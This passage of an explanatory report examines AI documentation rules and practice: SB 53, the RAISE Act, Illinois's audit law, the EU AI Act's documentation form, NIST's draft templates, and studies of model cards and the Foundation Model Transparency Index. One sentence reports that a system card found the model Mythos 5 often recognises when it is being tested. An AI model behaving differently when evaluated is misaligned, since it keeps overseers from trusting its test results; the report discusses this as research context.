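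SB 53 does more about timing. It would have prevented xAI from launching a frontier model six weeks before publishing a card, as it did with Grok 4 in 2025. OpenAI said it skipped a card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Under SB 53, that would depend on how much computing power was used to train it. Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a harder case, because the law exempts access that a developer gives mainly so that others can evaluate the model. A company could argue that the exemption covers a public preview, but the argument would be weak if people were using the preview for their ordinary work.

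The words "substantially modified" create a bigger loophole. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a change is big enough to need a new report. A company that updates its model every month can set a high threshold and report once a year.

A developer may redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. This partly answers the complaint that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer withheld information for security or to avoid embarrassment. However, the law requires only summaries, so a developer can leave awkward details out of the report and have no redaction to explain.

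New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, has the same list for release reports. Illinois repeats the list and also requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard. That description fits the topics, but none of the three statutes contains a form, even though California's legislators wrote in their findings that reporting should be "standardized". As a result, two developers can cover the same eleven items in ways that nobody can compare.

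In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content used for training, but there is no general duty to publish a model card. Providers of most high-risk systems will also have to enter basic facts about those systems in a public database.

### What customers who build on a model receive

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for the authorities and for businesses that build on the models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to do this and includes a form to fill in. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the form's eight topics: general information, model properties, distribution and licences, use, training process, data, computing resources, and energy consumption.

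The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* uses crosses to mark whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", the firms that put the model into their own systems. Downstream providers should get their items without asking, while the AI Office and national authorities get theirs only on request. The form has no column for the public. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information but doesn't commit them to publishing any of it.

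The form combines two lists from the act's annexes, which divide the information roughly as follows.

| Information | Customers | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, size, types of input and output | Yes | Yes |
| Technical requirements for integration | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the provider curated it | Yes | Yes |
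| Number of data points, and how the provider selected the data and looked for bias | No | Yes |
| Training methods and the reasons for design choices | No | Yes |
| Computing power, training time, energy use | No | Yes |

Most of this division is sensible. The Dutch recruitment firm has little use for knowing how long a model was trained, whereas a regulator can use the computing power to judge whether stricter rules apply. The row on bias is harder to defend, because the firm is about to use the model on job applicants and would especially like to know how the developer looked for bias in the training data. The firm can ask for more information, and companies that sign the Code promise to answer such requests, normally within 14 days, but a small firm has to know what to ask for.

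The act exempts free open-source models from this documentation unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. The duties apply from August 2025 for new models and August 2027 for older ones, the same timetable as for the training-content summary. A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

Businesses that use a finished high-risk system, rather than building on a model, will be entitled to instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, its known limits and how people should oversee it. The three American state laws don't require separate documentation for customers. A hospital in Chicago that builds on a frontier model can read the public report and any further documentation it can negotiate in its contract.

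### What only regulators see

The most detailed document the AI Act requires is the technical documentation for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The company that provides the system must write it before putting the system on the market and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) summarises the required contents as the system's purpose, design, data, tests, performance, risk management and plans for monitoring after the sale.

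The annex that lists the required contents uses the word "datasheets" for the description of the training data, including where the data came from and how it was labelled and cleaned. It also requires providers to report accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom they intend the system to be used, which makes disaggregated evaluation a legal duty. Providers must include dated and signed test reports.

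The Dutch firm will therefore have to record how well its tool works for groups such as women over 50, but a rejected applicant from that group cannot demand to see the result under this rule. She would have to rely on a regulator to request the file and notice a problem.

The EU has postponed the duties to produce these files and to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety rules.

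Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must give the AI Office more information than the form contains, including their evaluation strategies and results. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, they send the office a full report on each model and publish a summary only as far as necessary to deal with the risks. The public version of a safety assessment in Europe may therefore be much less detailed than the version the regulator receives.

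In California, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries go only to the state and are exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public. A late legislative analysis lists the removal of this public disclosure among the final changes, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, of which $1 million is 0.2%.

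What New York adds from January also goes mostly to the state. According to the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*:

- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery.
- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the reports, and from 2028 it will publish an annual summary with no names.
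- Large developers must file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs.
- The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York also requires each large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the topics in its safety framework, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. This wording may give the new office grounds to reject a vague framework. A permanent staff funded by the industry is probably the more important change, because the documentation rules can't be enforced unless someone reads the documents.

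### What Illinois's auditors will check

Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. Under the other arrangements described so far, the developer writes the document and a regulator may or may not examine it. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 that would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but legislators dropped the requirement.

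Morrison Foerster describes the audits as safety audits of frontier models, which overstates them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for an audit of compliance with one section of the act. The auditor has to establish whether the developer:

- published a safety framework that covers the ten required topics, and followed it;
- published a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model;
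- avoided materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- explained its redactions and kept the full versions.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority to do their jobs. But the act does not require anyone to repeat a test or to decide whether a model is safe.

Even so, an auditor with access to the unredacted material could check things that outside readers cannot, such as which results Anthropic had when it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for new weapons, who signed the decision, and whether omissions made the published account misleading.

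The auditor's hardest problem will be a vague framework. Almost any decision complies with a promise to "consider all relevant evidence" before a release, whereas an auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to withhold a model that scores above 60% on a certain test. Because Illinois can also fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, companies have an incentive to promise less. As a partial check, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it drops a promise.

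The auditor's independence is also limited. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings, but the developer chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again. The developer may also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take them off the premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also gets the redacted copy, and its right to request access is subject to the same redactions.

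*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the act as the start of a shift from developer-written documents to independent verification. It seems right about the direction, but for now auditors will verify procedures and statements more than the models themselves.

### NIST's templates

The state laws specify what documentation must cover but provide no common format. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on one, though it began for other reasons, mainly because companies said standard documents would save them time. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) presents NIST's first public draft, which has one template for datasets and one for models.

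| Field | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Optional |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | – |
| Design | – | Optional |
| Training | – | Optional |
| Evaluation | Optional | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Optional |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

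Each template has only one required field, which identifies the dataset or model. A company could give only a model's name and version number and truthfully claim that its document conforms to the template. It is also odd that describing the company's governance practices is recommended while reporting test results is optional.

The draft's rules for placing information are a better idea. Any test results in a document must go in the evaluation field, and nothing irrelevant may go there. If that field is missing, readers don't have to search 300 pages to know that the developer has given no results. Software could check thousands of documents in the same way.

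Anyone can make the templates stricter by writing a "profile", an add-on for a particular field or region. A profile can make an optional field required, but it can't make a required field optional. Amironesei and Dunietz expect a profile for medical data to require a privacy policy, but not one for astronomical images. They also supply default profiles. The one for datasets requires a description of what the data contain and where they came from. It also requires a version number and release date if outsiders can get the data.

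Some of the default's conditions let a team disclose less if it knows less, as Canada's impact questionnaire does. A team must describe personal information only if it knows the dataset contains some, so a team that never checked has nothing to declare. A risk analysis is compulsory only after someone has publicly traced harm to this dataset or a similar one. The field on annotators covers their role and how often they agreed, but not their pay, which Gebru and colleagues wanted in a datasheet.

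### Eight qualities and four trade-offs

Amironesei and Dunietz also list eight qualities of a good public document. Each one addresses a failure that turns up in practice.

| Quality | Meaning | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Accurate, with evidence | The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild gives two different totals for the people in it |
| Comprehensibility | As plain and short as possible | A system card of 319 pages |
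| Informativeness | Enough detail for readers to act on | Of 50 model cards from Hugging Face, one discussed ethics or bias |
| Judiciousness | Nothing irrelevant or unsafe to publish | A report that identifies where a model helps most in making a pathogen |
| Freshness | Matches the current version | A card that takes three weeks to approve, for a model that changes every two |
| Interoperability | Standard structure, readable by people and machines | EU training summaries in a different format from each company |
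| Findability and availability | Easy to locate and open | OpenAI's training summary on a general help page |
| Maintainability | Separate parts that are easy to update | Notes in a notebook that no longer match the model card |

The draft names four trade-offs among these qualities. Informativeness trades off against judiciousness, freshness, and how easily people can read and maintain the documents, while continuous documentation trades off against a manageable workload. To improve readability, the draft suggests separate versions for different readers, or layers that open on request, like those already used in Google's Data Cards. Separate versions add maintenance work because each must be kept up to date.

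The NIST draft leaves companies to decide the rest according to their "organizational objectives", a phrase it uses throughout. This is realistic, since NIST cannot know what a hospital or a chip maker needs. But keeping secrets from competitors is also an organisational objective. A developer that publishes almost nothing can say that it weighed informativeness against judiciousness and chose judiciousness, and the draft contains no standard that a critic could use to show that the choice was wrong.

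The draft gives more concrete advice on staffing. It says a company should appoint a "documentarian" to coordinate the work, ask for clarification and raise concerns while others are still building the dataset or model. This person should not write everything, because the engineers who chose the data or ran the tests know things that nobody else does. Managers should provide time and money, and count documentation in performance reviews. The role resembles that of Microsoft's responsible AI champions, but the draft gives the documentarian no power to delay a release.

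### Leaving whole systems out

The draft covers only datasets and models. It defines a model as the architecture and parameters, excluding any filters that a company ships with it, so a single document would describe both Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ only in their filters.

Amironesei and Dunietz leave out whole systems because, they explain, practices for documenting them are less mature and they found no principled way to include some components and exclude others. This is a real difficulty, since if a safety filter belongs in the document, then perhaps the search index, the instructions to the model and the pop-up warning do too. But people encounter AI as whole systems, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems will apply at that level. IBM's FactSheets and several other templates already describe whole systems, so there is existing work to build on.

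The draft may become an international standard, though not soon. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and will publish a final version. It will then pass the text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the joint AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Both the committee and the subcommittee must agree to take it on, and other countries can then rewrite it. The resulting standard would be voluntary, but it could still have some legal effect because SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks.

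### CLeAR and TechOps

The CLeAR Documentation Framework, which Kasia Chmielinski and colleagues published in 2024, is an earlier attempt to describe good documentation. Its authors include people who had worked on the Dataset Nutrition Label, model cards and FactSheets. Its four principles are that documentation should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust, where "robust" means that it stays useful and current over time. These principles largely overlap with NIST's interoperability, comprehensibility, informativeness, freshness and maintainability.

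CLeAR's principles cover systems as well as datasets and models, but it offers no template of its own, so it is better for judging a document than for writing one. NIST's placement rule does more to make documents comparable than a principle can, because two people will agree on whether a field is empty even if they disagree about whether documents are comparable.

Lucaj and colleagues, whose affiliations include Volkswagen, Zalando and the Technical University of Munich, wrote the TechOps templates to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The three open-source templates cover data, models and applications, and refer to one another to avoid repetition. Every version is kept permanently, so an investigator can see what a company knew on a given date.

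An example from Lucaj and colleagues shows what an application template is for. A clothing retailer wanted to recommend sizes from customers' photographs, using the model ALiSNet to trace the outline of each body. According to the model's document, it works equally well across gender and skin tone but slightly less well for some body shapes. Even for the worst of these, the average error was smaller than that of a trained person with a tape measure. But other components use the outline and may enlarge a small error, so Lucaj and colleagues advise the retailer to test the whole system on different body shapes. NIST's draft has no template for recording the result of that test.

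The 15 people interviewed about the templates were mostly researchers and developers in industry. The counts come from the user numbers attached to each finding.

| Response | People |
|---|---|
| Unaware of the AI Act's documentation requirements | 13 |
| Concerned about repeating information across the templates | 8 |
| Concerned that the templates would overwhelm someone with one specific task | 7 |
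| Found TechOps easier to follow technically than existing templates such as datasheets | 5 |

Seven people worried that TechOps was too much, including all five who found it easier. Apparently, a form can be too long for the person filling it in even if every question is clear. Only two people knew the legal requirements, and both were legal academics.

Two developers did not see why they should record hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose for training. The researchers gave the example of lending, where a team that tunes a model only for overall accuracy may lower approval rates for groups that lenders used to reject. They added similar explanations to later versions. Other participants said that developers would mainly record what software could collect as they coded, which is consistent with the wish for automation in earlier studies.

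The interviews are a reasonable way to improve a template but weak evidence that it works. The researchers were asking about their own product, recruited some participants through other participants, and had no comparison group. They say the templates provide enough documentation to certify compliance with the AI Act, but no regulator has been able to confirm this because the rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Lucaj and colleagues acknowledge that the templates won't fit every industry and that keeping such thorough documentation up to date may take too much time.

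### Comparability or form-filling

Supporters of mandates argue that voluntary documents are impossible to compare because each company reports what suits it. The EU's training-content summary is good evidence for their argument. Every provider must fill in the same fields, so the AI Accountability Lab could show that all the providers it assessed had left out the names of the websites they crawled. Before the EU required this information, providers could choose to omit it.

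Critics reply that people who have to fill in a form learn only how to complete it. The evidence for this is just as good, and includes OpenAI's vague entry in the same field and the repeated paragraph in Canada's benefits form. People who don't know what the law requires, like most of those in the TechOps study, are likely to treat each box as an obstacle to release.

The two sides are mostly describing different kinds of field. An auditor can see whether a version number, the size of a test or an error rate for older women is missing and can check it against the company's records, so boilerplate is easy to spot. Writers tend to use stock phrases in fields that call for judgement, such as who might be harmed or how seriously, because no answer is plainly wrong. Making these fields compulsory adds text but does not necessarily make writers think more carefully.

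By this measure, the American laws are specific about the wrong things. SB 53 requires facts such as the developer's website, but lets developers report the results of their risk assessments in any form. A stronger rule would require, for each threshold, the name and size of every test, the model's score, human experts' score, and the result the company had decided in advance would count as crossing the threshold.

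The best objection to such a rule is that tests become obsolete. If a legislature had named a benchmark in 2024, every developer would by now be reporting scores near 100%. Companies would also train for whatever test the law named. These are reasons to keep the names of tests out of statutes, but a statute could still require common fields (the size, the score and the human comparison) for whatever tests the developer used. It could leave the choice of tests to a document that experts can revise every year. NIST's profiles have the right structure for this, although nobody has yet written one for dangerous capabilities.

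## How much companies disclose

Most documentation laws are too recent to have changed much, so studies of disclosure still mainly show what companies chose to publish. Researchers usually measure disclosure with a list of yes-or-no questions, as Bhat and colleagues did with model cards. The best-known example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other US universities have published three times since October 2023. ("Foundation model" means a general-purpose model.) A company earns one point for each of 100 items it discloses about its flagship model.

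### From a question to a score

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues first wrote the indicators and had outside researchers review them. They then invited 23 developers to answer all 100 questions about the flagship model each had in May 2025, and seven agreed. The team wrote reports for six other prominent companies, using public documents and an AI agent that searched for anything the researchers had missed. Two team members scored each answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then correct or add to its answers, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. That is nearly a quarter of the final average, so a reader who relied only on the original documents would have found much less.

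Indicator 13, "data processing methods", shows how strict the scoring can be. The question is how the developer turns the data it acquires into the data it trains on, and the company gets the point only if it lists all its methods. The sample answer is a six-step process that includes removing duplicates and keeping only English text. The table compares two real answers, from Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* and Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

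| | Anthropic, Claude 4 | IBM, Granite 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer | The system card | IBM's own report |
| Answer | Several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification" | Eight steps, from removing code without a permissive licence to scoring the difficulty of training examples |
| Scorers' reason | "Including" leaves open whether the list is complete, and "cleaning" could mean many things | The methods are clear |
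| Score | 0 | 1 |

The rule is harsh but sensible, because readers cannot learn whether Anthropic removed personal information from a list that may be partial. But Anthropic also got zero on the next two indicators, where it disclosed nothing, so readers cannot distinguish partial disclosure from none by looking at the total.

### The 2025 scores

The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition.

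| Company | Score | Change from 2024 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Researchers |
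| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Researchers |

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. One reason is that a company can use its report to disclose things it has never published, such as how it organises its staff. Companies that agree to write a report may also be more open to begin with. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or downloadable model weights. Writing a report could hardly help with these, yet the companies that wrote one still averaged 4.6 points, against 3.5 for the others. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Writing a report doesn't guarantee a good score, since Anthropic didn't write its own and still did better than four of the seven companies that did.

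The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build on a model and so have reason to ask about it. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, an IBM researcher sums up the sales pitch as showing customers how the model was made.

Wan and colleagues take the wide range of scores as evidence that openness is largely a company's choice. That is partly true, but disclosure is riskier for some companies than for others. IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer puts its model at $7 million to $8 million. A developer that spends far more has more to lose if a rival learns its methods, and the developers of the models that probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. IBM's score shows that nearly full disclosure is practical for a fairly small model sold to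 businesses, but it is weaker evidence about how much OpenAI could practically disclose.

The researchers disclose that Stanford's centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not affect the scores. Readers can partly check that claim because the centre publishes every answer with the reason for its score.

### What companies keep to themselves

On average, companies disclose much more about the rules they set for customers than about what went into a model or what happened after its release.

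| Subject | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power and its environmental effects | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Release, including terms of use and change logs | 69% |
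| Safeguards for customers who build on the model | 75% |

Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many data licensing deals. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental effects of training.

Companies also disclosed much more about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 published results of capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability scores attract customers, while a record of known risks could help someone sue. Even the capability results are hard to check. Only two companies published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how many of the test questions were also in the training data.

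### Did companies become more secretive?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The researchers changed their method in both 2024 and 2025, so the rise and fall may not mean that companies disclosed more and then less.

For the first edition, the researchers scored only public information. In 2024, they asked companies to write reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the 21-point rise therefore came from asking companies for information. The improvement was real because the information became public, but it may be weak evidence of what companies would have published unprompted.

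The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because both the companies and the questions changed. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower and two scored higher, and the table shows an average fall of only five or six points among them. Most of the remaining difference comes from the change in companies. The four companies added in 2025 averaged about 22, while the five that dropped out must have averaged over 60 in 2024.

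Even five or six points may exaggerate the change, because only nine of the 100 indicators in 2025 were the same as before. Another 36 were revised and 55 were new. Some revisions deliberately raised the standard. Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point by describing its language model as capable of "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A company could therefore publish the same information as before and get a lower score. Mistral and Anthropic also stopped writing their own reports, which may account for part of Mistral's 37-point fall.

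Wan and colleagues made the most controlled comparison by looking at the same companies' answers to the same indicators in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. Neither company disclosed these facts in 2025. Meta had reported using 16,000 chips of a named type, but for its newer model it gave the type and the total hours without the number of chips. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations and did not give a new average, so the comparison cannot show how common such losses of information were.

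Participation is better evidence of declining openness because the wording of the indicators does not affect it. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 submitted a report, but 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy. It's fair to conclude that several large developers became less open, but not that the industry's transparency fell by 17 points.

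The 2025 edition, still the latest at the start of December 2026, covers models such as Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced several times. Wan and colleagues expected the EU's compulsory summaries of training content to raise scores in the next edition, and had aligned their data questions with the EU template. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which covers 13 organisations, describes progress as uneven and warns that companies increasingly share information privately.

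### Thousands of ordinary model cards

The index covers a few famous companies, but most public models come from much smaller developers. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

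| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they made the model but not how well it worked. Popular models had better cards, but fewer than half of the top 100 had an evaluation section. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses, and the evaluation sections tended to give overall scores rather than results by group.

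Convenience strongly affects whether a model card includes an environmental section. Of the 639 such sections, 542 appear to have come from tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. Without those tools, about 0.3% of cards would have had the section.

Liang and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on whether a card affects how people use a model. They chose 42 popular models with no card or a card of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for them, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, using 92 similar models as a control group.

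| Batch | Models with new cards | Their change in downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

The control group for the first batch rose by 2.4%, so the new cards had no visible effect there. The controls for the second batch showed no significant change, so the 29% change looks like a real effect. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't convincing, because the second batch went online only a week later and its three-week period also included Thanksgiving. The holiday should also have affected the control group. The two batches were small and their results were very different, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the new cards have an effect.

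Downloads are also a questionable measure of a model card's success, because a useful card can reduce them. For example, a clinic that reads "not for medical diagnosis" may rightly look for another model.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found a similar imbalance in a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while about 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias and unsuitable uses. The cards often mentioned safety, bias and limitations without giving details. These figures are not good evidence of a large improvement since 2022, when only 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section. Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site, including thousands for obscure models, while the newer sample is much smaller, and the two teams defined their categories differently.

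The cards are also hard to compare because their section names vary. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different names, including 97 for information about how to use the model. A program searching for "intended use" would miss most of the other names.

### Test results without the settings

Developers publish test scores more willingly than almost anything else, but often omit the settings that produced them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models into one searchable record. (The project is separate from the similarly named EvalCards template.) They checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, these settings also include the testing software, the plan and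 the limits.

At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The maximum answer length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. For example, a model might solve 80 of 100 maths problems when it has room to reason at length. A shorter limit might cut off 15 of those solutions, lowering the score to 65. If the developer reports the 80 without the limit, an outsider who gets 65 cannot tell whether the developer exaggerated or allowed longer answers.

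Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, but where results could be compared, they often differed. In 94 of the 181 groups of results that different organisations reported for the same measure, the figures differed by more than 5%.

Developers disclosed less than outside evaluators. For 180 pairs that both had reported, developers supplied 0.0% of the basic settings on average, and outside evaluators supplied 16.6%. The figure for developers may slightly understate what they disclose, because the project gets many of its results from leaderboards and automatic converters, which could miss a setting in the appendix of a long system card, though a reader would also have to find that appendix. The researchers' list of settings leaves out details such as the hardware and the random seed, so even a complete entry may not be enough to reproduce a score.

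The project's website gives a lower figure, with 78% of 134,652 results lacking at least one setting in November 2026, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*. As with the index's averages, the difference may reflect what the researchers counted. If the original results still have the same gaps, about a third of the roughly 84,000 results added since must include every expected setting. The new results may come from more careful sources, or the project may have changed which settings it expects.

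The benchmarks themselves were also thinly documented. The median benchmark had information for only about three of the 28 fields on the project's list (10.7%).

### What a completeness score misses

All these studies count which items on a list are present, so the results depend heavily on the list. xAI got 14 out of 100 from Wan and colleagues but about 80% from Mamirov and colleagues. The two teams studied different Grok models, and Mamirov and colleagues gave almost half of the total weight to safety topics such as jailbreaks, deception and cyber risk. The Stanford index gives a company one point for its organisation chart, the same as for testing risks before release. The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* (2026) uses 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's two open-weight models scored 31 out of 42, or 74%, on that benchmark, while OpenAI scored 35% in the Stanford index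 for its flagship model.

The studies also use different scorers. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on each item, which kept the cost of assessing 50 models under $3. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent, and an expert had to remove some material it returned that only looked relevant. An automated score without that check may be too high.

A company can also fill in a field without giving useful information. IBM earned a point for describing how it pays for licensed data, though it said only that it pays three suppliers "a license fee" and that its contract with a fourth forbids disclosure. A news publisher negotiating its own deal would learn nothing useful from this. At least five of IBM's other points are for saying that it does not do something, such as train on customers' prompts. Giving credit for a clear denial is reasonable, but these points can make a company appear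 to have disclosed more than it has.

The scorers check whether a company has answered a question, but not whether the answer is true. IBM said it had acquired no new data created by people. This earned it three points on questions about such data and the workers who make it. But IBM also listed "Scale" among its licensed sources, presumably Scale AI, which the index's instructions give as an example of a source of such data. Both answers may be correct, for instance if IBM licensed an existing dataset, but the published report contains no explanation.

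Specific answers are at least easier to test than one like "a license fee", which gives no figures to check. IBM reported training a model with 8 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, using 5.66 × 10²³ computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives 5.76 × 10²³. A large error in one of IBM's figures would have produced a mismatch, although the close match does not prove the figures are right.

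An answer can also be out of date. IBM's figure for computing power is for Granite 3.0, although the index scored Granite 3.3. If IBM trained the later version further, the true total is higher.

The length of a company's answers is also a poor guide to how much it discloses. Wan and colleagues found that answers had grown longer over the three editions, partly because the instructions now call for self-contained answers. Some of the additional text only explains why there is no answer. In Anthropic's report, 27 of the 100 questions have a statement that the information is proprietary instead of an answer.

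## What outside readers can do with the documents

Most outside readers want one answer that will help them make a decision, but a disclosure score only counts the questions a company has answered. If a Dutch firm builds a recruitment tool on an American company's language model, a regulator, a researcher, the firm itself, a journalist and a rejected applicant might all want to know whether the tool treats older people fairly. They would have to look in different documents, and the applicant would probably find nothing.

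### Five readers and their decisions

Public documents help a regulator decide whether to request more information, open an investigation or impose a fine, mainly by exposing gaps, such as the missing website names in the EU training summaries. A regulator can often demand unpublished documents too, but the developer also writes those and chooses most of the tests in them. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on a set of tests somebody built. To judge whether those tests were good, an official needs the tests themselves and colleagues who can run them.

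Long system cards best suit independent researchers, who decide which results to rely on and what to test next. A researcher can learn from Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 often recognises when it is being tested, and then try to make her own experiments look more like ordinary use. But Simula's analysis found that outsiders cannot repeat several of Anthropic's strongest results.

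As a customer, the Dutch firm has to decide which model to buy and what to check before relying on it. It can use a card to rule out a bad choice quickly, but no developer of a general-purpose model will have measured the model's error rate on Dutch CVs, so the firm must run its own trial. If the card gave results by age, the firm would know to include enough older applicants for a reliable error rate.

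Journalists without access to a model can still look for documents that contradict each other, such as Microsoft's two accounts of when Copilot Cowork asks for approval. Government forms are even more useful. Canada's published assessments and New Zealand's form for GovGPT contain officials' reasoning in their own words, so a reporter can quote a weak answer and ask the agency to defend it. Reporters usually lack the drafts and internal objections, so they can show that an answer was wrong but seldom who knew it was wrong.

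The rejected applicant is in the worst position. She has to decide whether to challenge the rejection, and she may not know that software had any part in it. Only regulators can see the firm's test results for her age group. Even those results would not show what the tool did with her application, because documentation of a model or product does not record individual decisions.

### Nineteen experts read the documents

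For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova asked 19 experienced outsiders who inform AI policy or campaign on it what they thought of such documents. They held the hour-long sessions between July and October 2023. Thirteen participants worked in civil society and six in law or regulation, and 16 of the 19 were in the United States.

Each participant first described the questions an ideal document would answer, then chose one of five kinds of document: Google's Data Cards or Model Cards, Microsoft's Datasheets for Datasets or Transparency Notes, or Meta's System Cards. The researchers supplied a completed example, which the participant read while thinking aloud. Finally, they discussed scenarios in which companies might account for their systems in other ways.

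Participants considered the documents valuable, but many doubted that they helped protect people from harm. Kawakami and colleagues grouped these doubts under four barriers.

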